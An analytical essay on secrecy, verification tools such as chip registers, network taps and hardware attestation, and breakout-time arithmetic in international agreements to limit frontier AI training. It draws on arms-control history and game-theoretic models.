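A capability can deter an adversary only if the adversary knows about it, but some capabilities stop working once the adversary learns about them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) gives the example of American methods for tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. The United States kept its success secret because the Soviets could respond with quieter submarines. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the United States needed years to recover part of the ability.

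Green and Long argue that a state should conceal a capability that it could not replace and that an opponent could easily counter, but can reveal one that has substitutes and that an opponent would be slow to counter. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about it. The interception method was useful but not unique, and changing their communications would have been expensive for the Soviets. The summary of Green and Long's later article, *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), reports the same pattern in peacetime competition.

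A state can also reveal what a weapon does without revealing how. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked while allegedly feeding it false technical details. In 1988 the Central Intelligence Agency had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure. This is weak evidence that the deception succeeded, because the claim comes partly from one of the people who designed it and a countermeasure might have taken years anyway. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, likewise argues that a state need not choose between revealing and concealing. He adds that secrecy may lead forces to use a weapon badly if it keeps them from practising with it in realistic conditions.

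Disclosure can also mislead. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes states that reveal part of a capability so that rivals spend money defending against something they only partly understand.

### What outsiders know about AI

In 2026, outsiders can trace who owns most frontier chips but not where most of them are. They can test a model once it is on sale, but they depend on what the developer chooses to say about an unreleased one.

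Washington and Beijing have said still less about military use, and have not explained even their November understanding on human control.

Leaders and followers probably have different reasons for silence, though this is an inference from Green and Long's tests, which they did not apply to AI. A leader has most reason to hide its training methods, because a rival could copy them quickly. It can safely reveal the size of its data centres, which a rival cannot match without chips and power. It may also advertise what its models can do, although followers then learn which goals are within reach.

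A follower might hide weakness, so that the leader cannot measure its lead, or hide strength, so that the leader does not tighten export controls. Moonshot's conduct would fit the second motive. It released Kimi K3 for anyone to test but has not answered the American claims about its chips. It would also have reason to stay silent if it were worried only about its legal position.

Companies also need customers and investors, so they publicise abilities that their governments might prefer to keep quiet. A government that wanted Israeli-style silence about AI would have to restrain its own industry or do the work in secret.

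### Whether AI opacity could deter

Baliga and Sjöström's argument for ambiguity applies poorly to AI in one respect, because they assume for simplicity that weapons are worth nothing to a normal state in peacetime. In the example, if a successful programme were worth more than 3.6 in peacetime, the state would start one even if nobody threatened it. A frontier model may be worth a lot commercially, so doubt about whether a state has a secret model is unlikely to persuade that state not to train one.

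Opacity could still discourage an attack, such as sabotage of a data centre. Let p be the rival's estimate of the chance that the state has a dangerous AI capability. Let c be the extra cost of attacking the state if it does, and d the cost of leaving it alone. The rival holds back if its gain from attacking a state without the capability is less than

p(c − d)

With p = 0.5, c = 10 and d = 3, doubt deters any rival whose gain is below 3.5. Suppose the rival also sees a 10% chance that the capability would bring a lasting advantage, which would mean a loss of 100 for the rival. That adds 10 to d and lowers the threshold to −1.5. A rival that would lose 1 by attacking a state without the capability now attacks, as a tough dove would.

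Uncertainty about what AI can do can therefore provoke a rival as well as weaken deterrence. Doubt becomes more provocative if the rival questions whether the AI model could help the state fight back, which lowers c, or fears an unlikely but decisive loss, which raises d. An unfinished training run is the worst case because it cannot yet defend anyone but may already frighten a rival. Opacity seems more likely to deter when it concerns finished tools with familiar effects, such as software for attacking computer networks. These are inferences from a model of older weapons, and no known case tests them.

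A rival could also respond to doubt by speeding up its own training, which is less dangerous than sabotage and therefore more likely.

Daley's agreement would remove doubt about whether a large run was taking place, but both sides could still hide what the resulting model could do. Notice of a run raises p, which makes a rival more cautious if c is larger than d and more alarmed if c is smaller. A state that expected alarm would have reason to follow its notice with some evidence of the model's limits.

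## Costly transparency

If a compliant state lost nothing by showing a rival its data centres, it would do so. Only violators would refuse, so a refusal would reveal a violation. When states do lose something by opening up, some compliant ones refuse too, which makes a refusal weaker evidence of a violation.

Suppose ten of 100 states are violating an agreement and never open up, because inspectors would catch them. If half of the 90 compliant states also stay closed because they find openness too burdensome, 55 states are closed and ten of them are violators. A closed state then has an 18% chance of being a violator, compared with 10% before any state had the chance to open up.

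The number of compliant states that stay silent depends on how others interpret silence. In a hypothetical example, a silent state loses 2.75 times the probability of guilt that others assign to it, and compliant states' losses from opening up are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If half of the compliant states are silent, others assign each silent state an 18% probability of guilt, so it loses 2.75 × 18%, or about 0.5. The half that would lose more than 0.5 by opening up therefore stay silent, and the situation is stable. But if every compliant state opened up, others would be certain that a silent state was guilty. It would lose 2.75, more than any compliant state would lose by opening up, so full openness is also stable under the same assumptions.

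Nuclear inspections are closer to the open outcome. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, others may presume that a state is in violation if it refuses to cooperate. They add that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a breach. No government yet opens its AI data centres to a rival, so others can infer almost nothing from a refusal today. An agreement could change that, but only if states signed it, which depends on what they would lose by being open.

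### When monitoring exposes too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states rarely limit their weapons because letting a rival check for cheating may also reveal information that would help the rival in a war or an arms race. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. Fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control is so rare, they argue, because a state can always let its rival check.

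In the model, two states bargain repeatedly. One of them decides whether to admit monitors from the other and whether to arm in secret. The monitoring state may detect an attempt to arm, but never raises a false alarm. Under a deal, it rewards the other state for not arming and withdraws the reward if it catches a violation.

The first is that cheating must not pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, k is its cost, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is what the state gains by having the weapons instead of being caught without them. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding conflict, so it is the most the monitor can offer as a reward. A payoff one period away is worth δ times as much as one today.

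The second condition is that neither side must do better by breaking the deal openly:

1 + δW + R ≤ 1 / (1 − δ)

W is the payoff the monitor could expect from a conflict after using what it had learned, and R is the payoff the other state could expect if it expelled the monitors and armed. The right-hand side is the total value of lasting peace. If W and R add up to more than that, no division of the benefits can satisfy both sides.

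For example, let δ = 0.9, so peace is worth 10. Conflict would give the monitor 6 and the other state 2, so S = 2. The weapons would raise the other state's share to 7, so G = 5. Trying to arm lowers its payoff by 0.1 and succeeds 20% of the time. The first condition then requires a detection rate of about 31%. If satellites can achieve that, the two sides can make a deal without inspections. If satellites detect only 10% of attempts, the state has to admit inspectors, and the second condition allows W to rise by at most 1.1, from 6 to 7.1.

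The table assumes that whatever the monitor gains from exposed information, the other state loses. This raises the necessary detection rate, because a state in a weaker position has more to gain from arming.

| | Rise in W for each extra ten points of detection | Detection needed | Most detection the state can safely allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mild trade-off** | 0.2 | 37% | 66% |
| **Severe trade-off** | 0.4 | 51% | 38% |

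In the mild case, any detection rate from 37% to 66% supports a deal. In the severe case none does, even though both sides would prefer a deal to conflict.

If monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the monitoring state would learn of a violation at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by trying one. This result depends on that state being able to respond as well after a breach as before the deal. A state that had slowed its own AI training under an agreement might not be able to catch up.

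### What governments feared from inspectors

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq, the interwar arms conferences and the Cold War. The interwar powers limited large warships, whose construction spies could watch, but reached no agreement on land and air forces, which they could not have checked without inspections.

Britain resisted inspections because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, which was embarrassing but not a violation. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty to defend France against German attack, and inspectors might have shown France that Britain could not do so. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

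The argument also requires that inspections would have worked. Coe and Vaynman cite the Allied supervision of Germany after 1919, which British and French officials considered effective. But Germany was warning sites before visits and training pilots at Lipetsk in Russia, so those officials could not see clearly what was happening. Inspections of air forces might therefore have failed even if no government had feared being inspected.

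The negotiations on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s are better evidence, because the same two governments changed their minds about the same weapons. Satellites could lose track of these missiles because they travelled on mobile launchers, so a ban needed inspections. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections at their own sites either. They then devised a narrower scheme that gave inspectors access to a single missile production plant, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

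The Soviet leadership also changed its view of the risk, concluding that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, not military secrets. This change is weaker evidence for the theory, because the trade-off seems to have eased partly when the leadership decided it wanted a deal. Researchers would need a measure of exposure that did not depend on what officials said about it.

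Coe and Vaynman say Saddam obstructed inspectors in Iraq because he feared for his life. In their account, the palaces and the security office that inspectors needed to see also held secrets about how he was protected, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. They reject the usual view that he wanted to keep Iran in doubt.

### South Africa's proof after the fact

A state can also wait to open up until it has less to lose. When South Africa disclosed its nuclear weapons in March 1993, it had already dismantled them, so inspectors could learn little that an enemy might use. The disclosure did not prove that nothing was left. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to check it without the records that officials had destroyed, and did not finish until 2010.

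Proof after the fact therefore depends on records that a state keeps before it is ready to show them. A cryptographic commitment could help. The state would run its training logs through a function that turned them into a short string, and give its rival the string, which would not reveal the logs. If the state later produced the logs, the rival could run them through the same function and check that the result matched, so the state could not change them without being caught. A match would show that the logs had not changed, but not that they were complete or true when the state made them.

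### Control over what monitors collect

The missile sensor of 1987 worked because both sides could limit what it recorded. Vaynman develops this idea in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, which examines how new technology affects the trade-off. Better unilateral monitoring makes agreements easier because it exposes only what a rival could already collect, but better concealment makes them harder because monitors then need more access.

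For cooperative monitoring, she stresses "demonstrable control", meaning that the inspected state can limit what an instrument collects and confirm that the limit holds. Nuclear disarmament researchers have designed information barriers, which measure a warhead while keeping sensitive design data from inspectors. However, to prove that such a device does nothing else, the monitoring state may have to reveal how its own equipment works, which the Americans refused to do with their telemetry receivers.

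Control cannot help when the evidence of compliance is the information a state wants to keep secret. If a treaty requires a state to show that a weapon is absent from its bases, the state has to reveal where the bases are, which gives its rival a list of targets.

### Chip registers

Researchers have proposed several tools that might give AI monitors this kind of control. The table compares five of them.

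| Tool | What it could show | What else it would reveal | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Which chips a state declares, and where they are | The size and location of its computing power | Proposed; some location technology exists |
| Network tap with re-running | That a sample of the logged work is genuine | The content of the traffic, unless a trusted machine does the checking | Pilot under way; no results published |
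| Limit on links between chips | That chips cannot exchange enough data for ordinary large-scale training | The amount and timing of traffic | Small test in July |
| Hardware attestation | Which program a chip ran | Little by design, but more if the hardware has a hidden flaw | In use for less sensitive work |
| Jointly verified data centre | The result of an agreed test on secret data | The result and the timing of the test | Not yet built |

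A register is the simplest of these and has a nuclear precedent. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 IAEA tools, including a confidential list of all the nuclear material at a facility, which the agency compares with its own measurements to see whether any is missing. The AI equivalent would list chips, servers, networking equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because no international body has the power to demand one. She is more hopeful about a public database of news, research papers and shipping records, which researchers could build without any state's consent. The database would expose no new secrets, but it could not show what a cluster was computing.

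Technology for checking a chip's location is further along. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites a Reuters report from December 2025 that Nvidia had built some. But a register only helps monitor the chips it covers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues aims to track most of the world's AI chips, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a violator might develop prohibited methods on a small hidden cluster and then use them in a large training run at a monitored one. It suggests that inspectors could review all the code for large monitored runs. This could expose the prohibited method, but it would also show a rival how the developer's best models work.

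### Checking the work between chips

A network tap copies the data that passes between chips. In one version, the operator logs the requests that a model receives and the answers it gives, and a separate cluster re-runs some of the requests to see whether the answers match. If a share f of the log is false and the verifier re-runs n entries at random, its chance of finding at least one false entry is

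1 − (1 − f)^n

A training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would take up about 24% of a year's work at a site with 10,000 H100s. If the operator covered it with false entries, re-running 11 entries would give a 95% chance of finding a false one. Even if only 1% of the entries were false, about 300 re-runs would give the same chance. Checking therefore needs little computing power, provided that every link has a tap and every false entry fails the test. The second condition is difficult to meet because chips do not always produce identical answers to the same request. The verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a violator might exploit that tolerance.

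In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes a pilot of this method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo gives no results and has an interest in the method's success. Baker and colleagues think operators could fit some taps to existing chips, but that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around them.

A limit on how fast data can move between chips reveals less, because the monitor needs to know only how much data moves, not what it contains. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that a cap of 1 megabyte a second would stop their training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. Text and video generation stayed well below the cap, but image generation peaked at about 0.7 megabytes a second, which leaves a fairly small margin for a busier service.

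The cap would also slow low-communication training. At 1 megabyte a second, one exchange of 1.3 trillion bytes, for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, would take about 15 days. A hundred-day run would allow only about six exchanges, unless the developer compressed them. However, first loading a model onto the chips for permitted inference would also exceed the cap. An exemption for loading would create a loophole, because an exchange between training sites can be about the same size as a model.

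### Attestation and a shared data centre

With hardware attestation, a chip produces a signed record of the program it ran. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists it among a few verification mechanisms and cautions that developers' own reports cannot replace outside checks. Some Nvidia chips already offer a related feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, this works today on a limited scale for less sensitive uses, but the most sensitive ones would need serious investment in security.

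A state would also have to trust the chip. Harack and colleagues explain that nobody can check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, and that chips with new verification features would take years to make up a useful share of the world's supply. Beijing would have to trust that Nvidia, an American company, had added no hidden functions to the chips used at sites in China, and Washington would have to trust Huawei's chips in the same way. Simpler devices outside the chip might be ready after several months of concentrated work, and the two countries could make them together in older factories.

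Amodo reports that another company, Lucid Computing, is testing verification mechanisms on racks of H100 servers against a government-funded team of attackers. The team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes. This is a better test than a developer's own demonstration, though an intelligence agency would have more time and money than this team.

The most ambitious proposal is a data centre that rivals build, secure and inspect together, and use only for verification. The inspected state would first make commitments to the data and code used at its own sites. It would later encrypt the originals and send them to the shared centre, which would check them against the commitments and run the other side's tests. According to Lawfare, each side can be certain that the right program ran on the right data, but the verifier sees only the result. The verifier could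 also keep its tests secret so the inspected state could not prepare for them.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre. A version shared by two governments would be harder, because both would have to trust the building, the equipment and the staff. It also would not reveal a cluster that a state had never declared. Koopmanschap and Barten add that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may stop verification before technical limits do.

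### Better analysis and worse leaks

Harack and colleagues are optimistic about these tools. They write that, in theory, a system that proved compliance and revealed nothing else would remove the trade-off. They accept that no real system will be perfect, but think serious efforts could come close, using either confidential computing or new devices on the network. They also recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that monitors have less to discover by accident.

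Dong takes a similar view in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an essay published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. She argues that researchers should build technical means that reduce the need for political trust, instead of waiting for it to develop.

Daley agrees that such tools can limit what a single channel reveals, but doubts that this solves the problem. A rival could combine a series of compliance reports with satellite images, hiring records and data on power use. Gaps in chip availability, for example, might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Analytical systems that help detect violations also improve these inferences. A state that fears such inferences will restrict its data, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand further access.

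The earlier example shows how a better monitor could prevent a deal. With the mild trade-off, each extra ten points of detection raised W by 0.2, and a deal remains possible until that increase reaches about 0.32. Suppose new analytical tools extract 1.5 times as much additional detection from the same data, but 2.5 times as much useful intelligence. Each extra ten points of detection would then raise W by 0.33, and the deal would fail. But if the new tools also helped satellites detect 31% of attempts, the two sides could make a deal without cooperative monitoring.

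Nobody has measured which effect would be larger for AI. Daley cites research that reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, and notes that this does not show how a whole regime would perform against a state. His argument is strongest for long-lasting agreements, because stored data reveal more as analytical tools improve. Delaying the release of records would protect some secrets, such as the timing of current experiments, but it would also weaken the warning his agreement is meant to provide.

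He therefore wants both sides to test what each tool detects and what it leaks before negotiating positions become fixed. Shih and colleagues, who include American and Chinese researchers, also call for research and development that both countries trust. Their paper of 24 November 2026 draws lessons from past cooperation, then examines how to turn broad goals for governing AI into specific, checkable claims. The paper is a sign that specialists on both sides can discuss verification in the same terms, but it commits neither government. They say that practical arrangements will need further testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry.

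Technical work of this kind has preceded a political agreement before. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI is changing too quickly for another two-decade project, and proposes short rounds of testing that could begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones.

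## Latency and hedging

Even a perfect monitor would show only what a state's chips are doing now. A rival would also want to know how quickly the state could switch them to prohibited work, and an ordinary commercial AI industry can make that switch very fast.

A state has latency if it could quickly produce a restricted capability but has not done so. Hedging means deliberately keeping or building latency as insurance. Breakout means using that latency to break the limit. Under Daley's agreement, a country whose companies own a million chips has latency. If its government subsidises spare data centres in case the agreement collapses, the country is hedging. Neither breaches the agreement, but starting an undeclared run above the threshold does.

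Nuclear law makes a similar distinction. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, call a state latent if it can enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium but has not used this ability to acquire weapons, and point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows latency. A latent state would violate the treaty if it secretly made bomb material at a declared or hidden plant. But Harrington and Englert (2014), in *How Much Is Enough?*, explain that it could also leave the treaty on three months' notice and then use its plants as it liked. Leaving would be legal, though they expect it would provoke a very strong reaction, possibly a military one.

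Hedging is hard to prohibit because it is an intention. Ariel Levite, an early writer on the subject, counted states as hedging even if they only appear to keep a nuclear option open. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a government with the relevant industry also plans to keep that option open.

### What latency brings a state

Whitlark and Mehta find that 32 states have been latent at some time. Ten have or once had nuclear weapons, another 17 have had weapons programmes, and only five never went beyond energy. In their statistical analysis, rivalries, alliances and economic capacity do more than energy needs to explain which states become latent. A state that already wants a bomb has to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant to get one, so these findings do not show that latency leads to weapons.

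Harrington and Englert argue that latency can deter by itself, which they call weaponless deterrence. An enemy may hold back if it expects the state to rebuild and finish a bomb after an attack, and if the plants are too well protected to destroy without unacceptable losses. Whitlark and Mehta say their research suggests the deterrent benefit may be overstated. They cite Vipin Narang's argument that even a state with nuclear weapons needs a suitable plan for using them before they deter much.

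The evidence for latency as a bargaining tool is mostly historical. Whitlark and Mehta cite West Germany, whose latent capacity gave it leverage during the Cold War when it negotiated with Washington over what it would receive for forgoing the bomb. Such a bargain requires the other side to believe both that the state could build the bomb and that it will not do so once it receives what was agreed. More latency makes the threat to build more credible but the promise not to build less credible, a tension Tristan Volpe has studied in his work on latency as leverage.

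Whitlark and Mehta warn that a state with no wish for weapons may still struggle to prove its good intentions in a tense region, and that its neighbours may start programmes of their own. They also find that the United States is more likely to offer cooperation to latent states with open programmes. Openness may help, but American allies probably have less to hide and are more likely to receive aid anyway.

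### Nuclear energy and nuclear weapons

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), the political scientist Nicholas Miller tests whether countries with nuclear power start weapons programmes more often than those without it, as would be expected if civilian technology made weapons hard to resist. He compares countries year by year, and counts a country as having an energy programme if it has a power reactor operating or under construction.

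| | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, 1954–2000** | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| **Weapons programmes that produced a weapon, since 1954** | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| **American assessments that underestimated a weapons programme** | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| **American assessments that overestimated one** | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| **Years of pursuing weapons in which the country faced American sanctions, 1945–2000** | 29% | 8.9% |

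The 0.51% in the first row, which seems to support the usual fear, represents only four weapons programmes in 780 country-years. One was Iran's, which began while its reactor project was dormant. Once Miller allows for wealth and industrial capacity, an energy programme raises the odds of starting a weapons programme by about 40%, which is far from statistically significant, while industrial capacity multiplies them by about seven. If he counts only reactors in operation, the difference in the first row reverses, with a rate of 0.17% for countries with reactors and 0.25% for those without. He accepts that so few cases limit what the tests can detect. The tests are good evidence against a large effect but cannot exclude a modest one.

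Miller's two explanations are that a public energy programme attracts intelligence agencies and inspectors, and that it depends on foreign suppliers who can cut it off. Sweden planned its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to produce plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s its reactors relied on American heavy water, so using them for a bomb would have put the energy programme at risk. Most Taiwanese officials at a 1977 meeting said they had to accept American demands because the United States controlled their reactor fuel.

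The intelligence figures are less reassuring for states that comply. When a country had an energy programme, analysts missed less but exaggerated more, and their assessments were right only slightly more often (37% against 33%). The figures come only from documents the government chose to declassify, and they do not measure suspicion of innocent countries, since all these countries were pursuing weapons. Still, a visible civilian industry seems to have drawn attention without making judgements much more accurate.

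A state can avoid the attention that hedging attracts by hiding its work. Narang, whom Miller quotes, argues that secrecy may let a state present its weapons "as a fait accompli". In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency judged that an Iraqi bomb would depend on a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor. By then Iraq was turning to uranium enrichment, which needs no reactor. It may have been only a few years from a basic weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the programme.

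Miller's result covers power reactors, and a country that runs reactors on imported fuel is not latent by Whitlark and Mehta's definition. Enrichment plants attract more suspicion because a small energy programme can rarely justify one economically. Commercial AI has no such division, because the capability that would make a state latent comes with ordinary commercial development and has a good business justification.

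The restraint from foreign suppliers may carry over better to AI. Chinese companies still want American-designed chips, so a threat to withhold them has some force. But Washington already restricts those sales, so it has less left to withhold, and the threat will weaken as China makes more of its own chips.

### Japan and Iran

In 2013, Japan and Iran were both among the six members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons that could enrich uranium, but other governments treated them very differently.

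Whitlark and Mehta call Japan arguably the most advanced latent state. It developed its nuclear programme openly and received substantial American military and economic assistance from 1972. Miller describes how the nuclear industry became an obstacle to a bomb. After North Korea's 2006 test, Japanese industry officials opposed even considering nuclear weapons because doing so could harm their plans for reprocessing fuel. He adds that the American security guarantee, public opposition and international norms also restrained Japan, and that their effects are hard to separate.

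Iran bought its first centrifuge design from Pakistan and kept its work secret until the early 2000s. The 2015 nuclear deal left Iran latent, about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. Iran then breached the deal step by step, and by the end of 2021 it was perhaps a month away.

In 2014, Harrington and Englert thought Iran was already benefiting from weaponless deterrence, and noted that its programme had brought it the direct talks with Washington it had long wanted. In 2019, Whitlark and Mehta expected other states to imitate Iran, partly because Iran had suffered less for its programme than Iraq and Syria, whose nuclear facilities other countries had attacked. That difference disappeared in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. The bombing also counts against the idea that latency deters attack, at least when an attacker can reach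 the plants. It made Iran's breakout time harder to estimate, because it now depended on how many centrifuges and how much enriched uranium had survived.

Comparing Japan with Iran shows that governments respond to more than technical capacity. It cannot show whether openness or a powerful ally mattered more, because Japan had both and Iran had neither. The United States and China are rivals and would judge each other's data centres accordingly, so both are closer to Iran's position than to Japan's.

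### Calculating breakout time

Breakout time runs from the decision to break a limit to possession of the restricted capability. At its simplest,

breakout time = work remaining / rate of work

The time a state needs to enrich uranium for a bomb depends on how fast its centrifuges work and how enriched its stockpile already is. Natural uranium contains about 140 heavy atoms for each light atom that can sustain a chain reaction. In Harrington and Englert's illustration, making ordinary reactor fuel removes 116 of the 140. A state with a stock of reactor fuel can therefore produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb much faster than if it started from natural uranium, using the same centrifuges.

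The time left in an AI training run is the number of FLOP still needed divided by the number of FLOP the chips perform each second. That rate is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's speed and utilisation. For example, 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP a second and running at 40% utilisation, perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second. They would complete 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

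| Chips | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |

A partly trained model is like the uranium stockpile. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and a state wants a model trained with twice that. Training it on 100,000 chips would take 58 days from scratch, or 32 days starting from a legal model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

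These times matter relative to how fast others can react. If a monitor took a week to notice a run and governments took three more weeks to send inspectors, the inspectors would arrive on day 28, just before 100,000 chips finished 10^26 FLOP. A million chips would have finished more than three weeks before the inspectors arrived. Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist whom Harrington and Englert quote, warned in 1979 that a state within weeks, days or hours of being able to use a nuclear explosive in effect already has one.

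A state without enough chips would need much longer. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale would take 12. He therefore recommends that a state withdrawing from an AI agreement give four months' notice, so that the others could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that had started building. Notice would not help against a state that already had the chips and broke out in secret.

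### Where the comparison with uranium fails

A commercial inference fleet is also reserve capacity. A company with a million chips could move 100,000 of them to a prohibited run and lose only a tenth of its service, which customers might not notice. The fastest breakout would use all the chips and could finish ten times sooner, but it would also be the most visible because the company's products would stop working.

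Uranium enriched for a bomb still has to be made into a weapon, which gives other states more time to respond. A trained AI model needs testing and adjustment, but no separate construction stage. Physicists know roughly how much uranium a bomb requires, but nobody knows how many FLOP would produce a decisive AI capability. An estimate of AI breakout time therefore rests on a guess about the compute required, and measures only how long a state would need to complete a training run of that size.

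Besides chips, a state needs suitable data, engineers who can keep a very large run going, and a training method that works at that scale. Without these, it would need longer than the times in the table. But a hedging state could prepare much of this legally, with small experiments and permitted runs. Finke warns that developers who expected a fixed-term agreement not to be renewed would use the time before it expired to prepare. Better training methods also shorten the run. If a new one tripled efficiency, 100,000 chips could match the original 29-day run in about ten days.

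### Breakout time during a long pause

Companies would probably keep buying chips under an agreement that limited only training. If a fleet of 100,000 chips doubled every six months, the time it needed to perform 10^26 FLOP would fall from 29 days to about a week after one year and to under two days after two years.

Gan (2026) models this problem in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Two countries pause frontier development, and one is six months behind. If the trailing country secretly resumes, it advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's methods, though this learning helps less as the gap closes. At the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speeds up with the square root of computing power. After two years of full compliance, catching up would take only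 5.7 months, although the visible gap had not changed.

He then asks how long monitoring can deter a breakout. If monitors find a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, their chance of finding it within a response window of w months is

1 − e^(−mw)

In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from cooperation, 3.2 from a successful breakout, and 1.0 from either an open race or a breakout that the other side catches in time. Breaking out stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught reaches 32%. Each country will spend at most 1.5 on monitoring, the difference between its payoffs from cooperation and a race. At the assumed price, that buys enough monitoring only if the window is at least 6.9 months, so the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. It would last 31.8 months at half that price and could not begin at twice that price.

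Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. At the 32% level, a state that broke out anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Gan also counts being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. Yet in Gan's calibration, a leader that waited out a full three-year pause would still reach the final level of capability first, so the follower's breakout matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

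Much therefore depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If both countries have large fleets and similar skills, each can respond to the other's breakout with its own. A country that notices after ten days and starts at once would finish about ten days behind, however fast the chips are. Gan finds that cooperation between equals is possible at the start only if a decisive lead takes at least 6.9 months to build. If a few weeks were enough, the same fleets would give both countries a reason to move first.

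### Making breakout slower

Capping the number of chips that companies may link together can slow breakout. With a cap of 10,000, a single cluster would need 289 days for 10^26 FLOP instead of 29. But developers can pool clusters, and Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each doing the work of one with 100,000. In Rahman's simulation, a run of 10^26 FLOP spread over many small sites produced a model only as good as one trained with a fifth of the computation. At that rate, the dispersed chips would need about 145 days to match the 29-day run. Larger clusters with better connections would lose less, so under a cap of 10,000 the run might take less than 145 days.

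Such a cap would slow ordinary inference only a little, because each copy of a model runs on a fairly small group of chips, but it would slow permitted training a great deal. Daley's agreement allows runs of any size if a state declares them, and the cap would slow declared runs as much as secret ones. The cap fits better with a treaty that bans large runs anyway.

Governments could also require companies to spread their chips over more sites, which would cost companies more in buildings and staff and give monitors more places to watch. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead consolidates chips in monitored facilities. That makes a secret run easier to detect, but a government that expelled the monitors would already have its chips in one place. Consolidation is the better choice if the main fear is a secret breakout, and dispersal if it is an open one.

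Finke describes proposals for joint custody, in which the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them could stop another's development by withholding its key. Breakout would then take as long as defeating the lock on the chips or building a fleet of unlocked ones. But if the key controlled the whole data centre, a rival could also switch off the AI services that hospitals and banks used, and few governments would accept that. A key that controlled only the fast links between clusters would be less dangerous, since inference could continue without them, but the rival could still block large training runs that were permitted.

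None of these measures stops chip fleets from growing, but a limit on new chips would. In Gan's model, the growth of computing power is one of the two inputs that most affect how long an agreement lasts. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would stop being worthwhile after 10.9 months instead of 18.9. A limit on new chips would also restrict permitted use more directly than the other measures, because companies could not expand to meet demand. The country with fewer chips would object that the limit made its disadvantage permanent.
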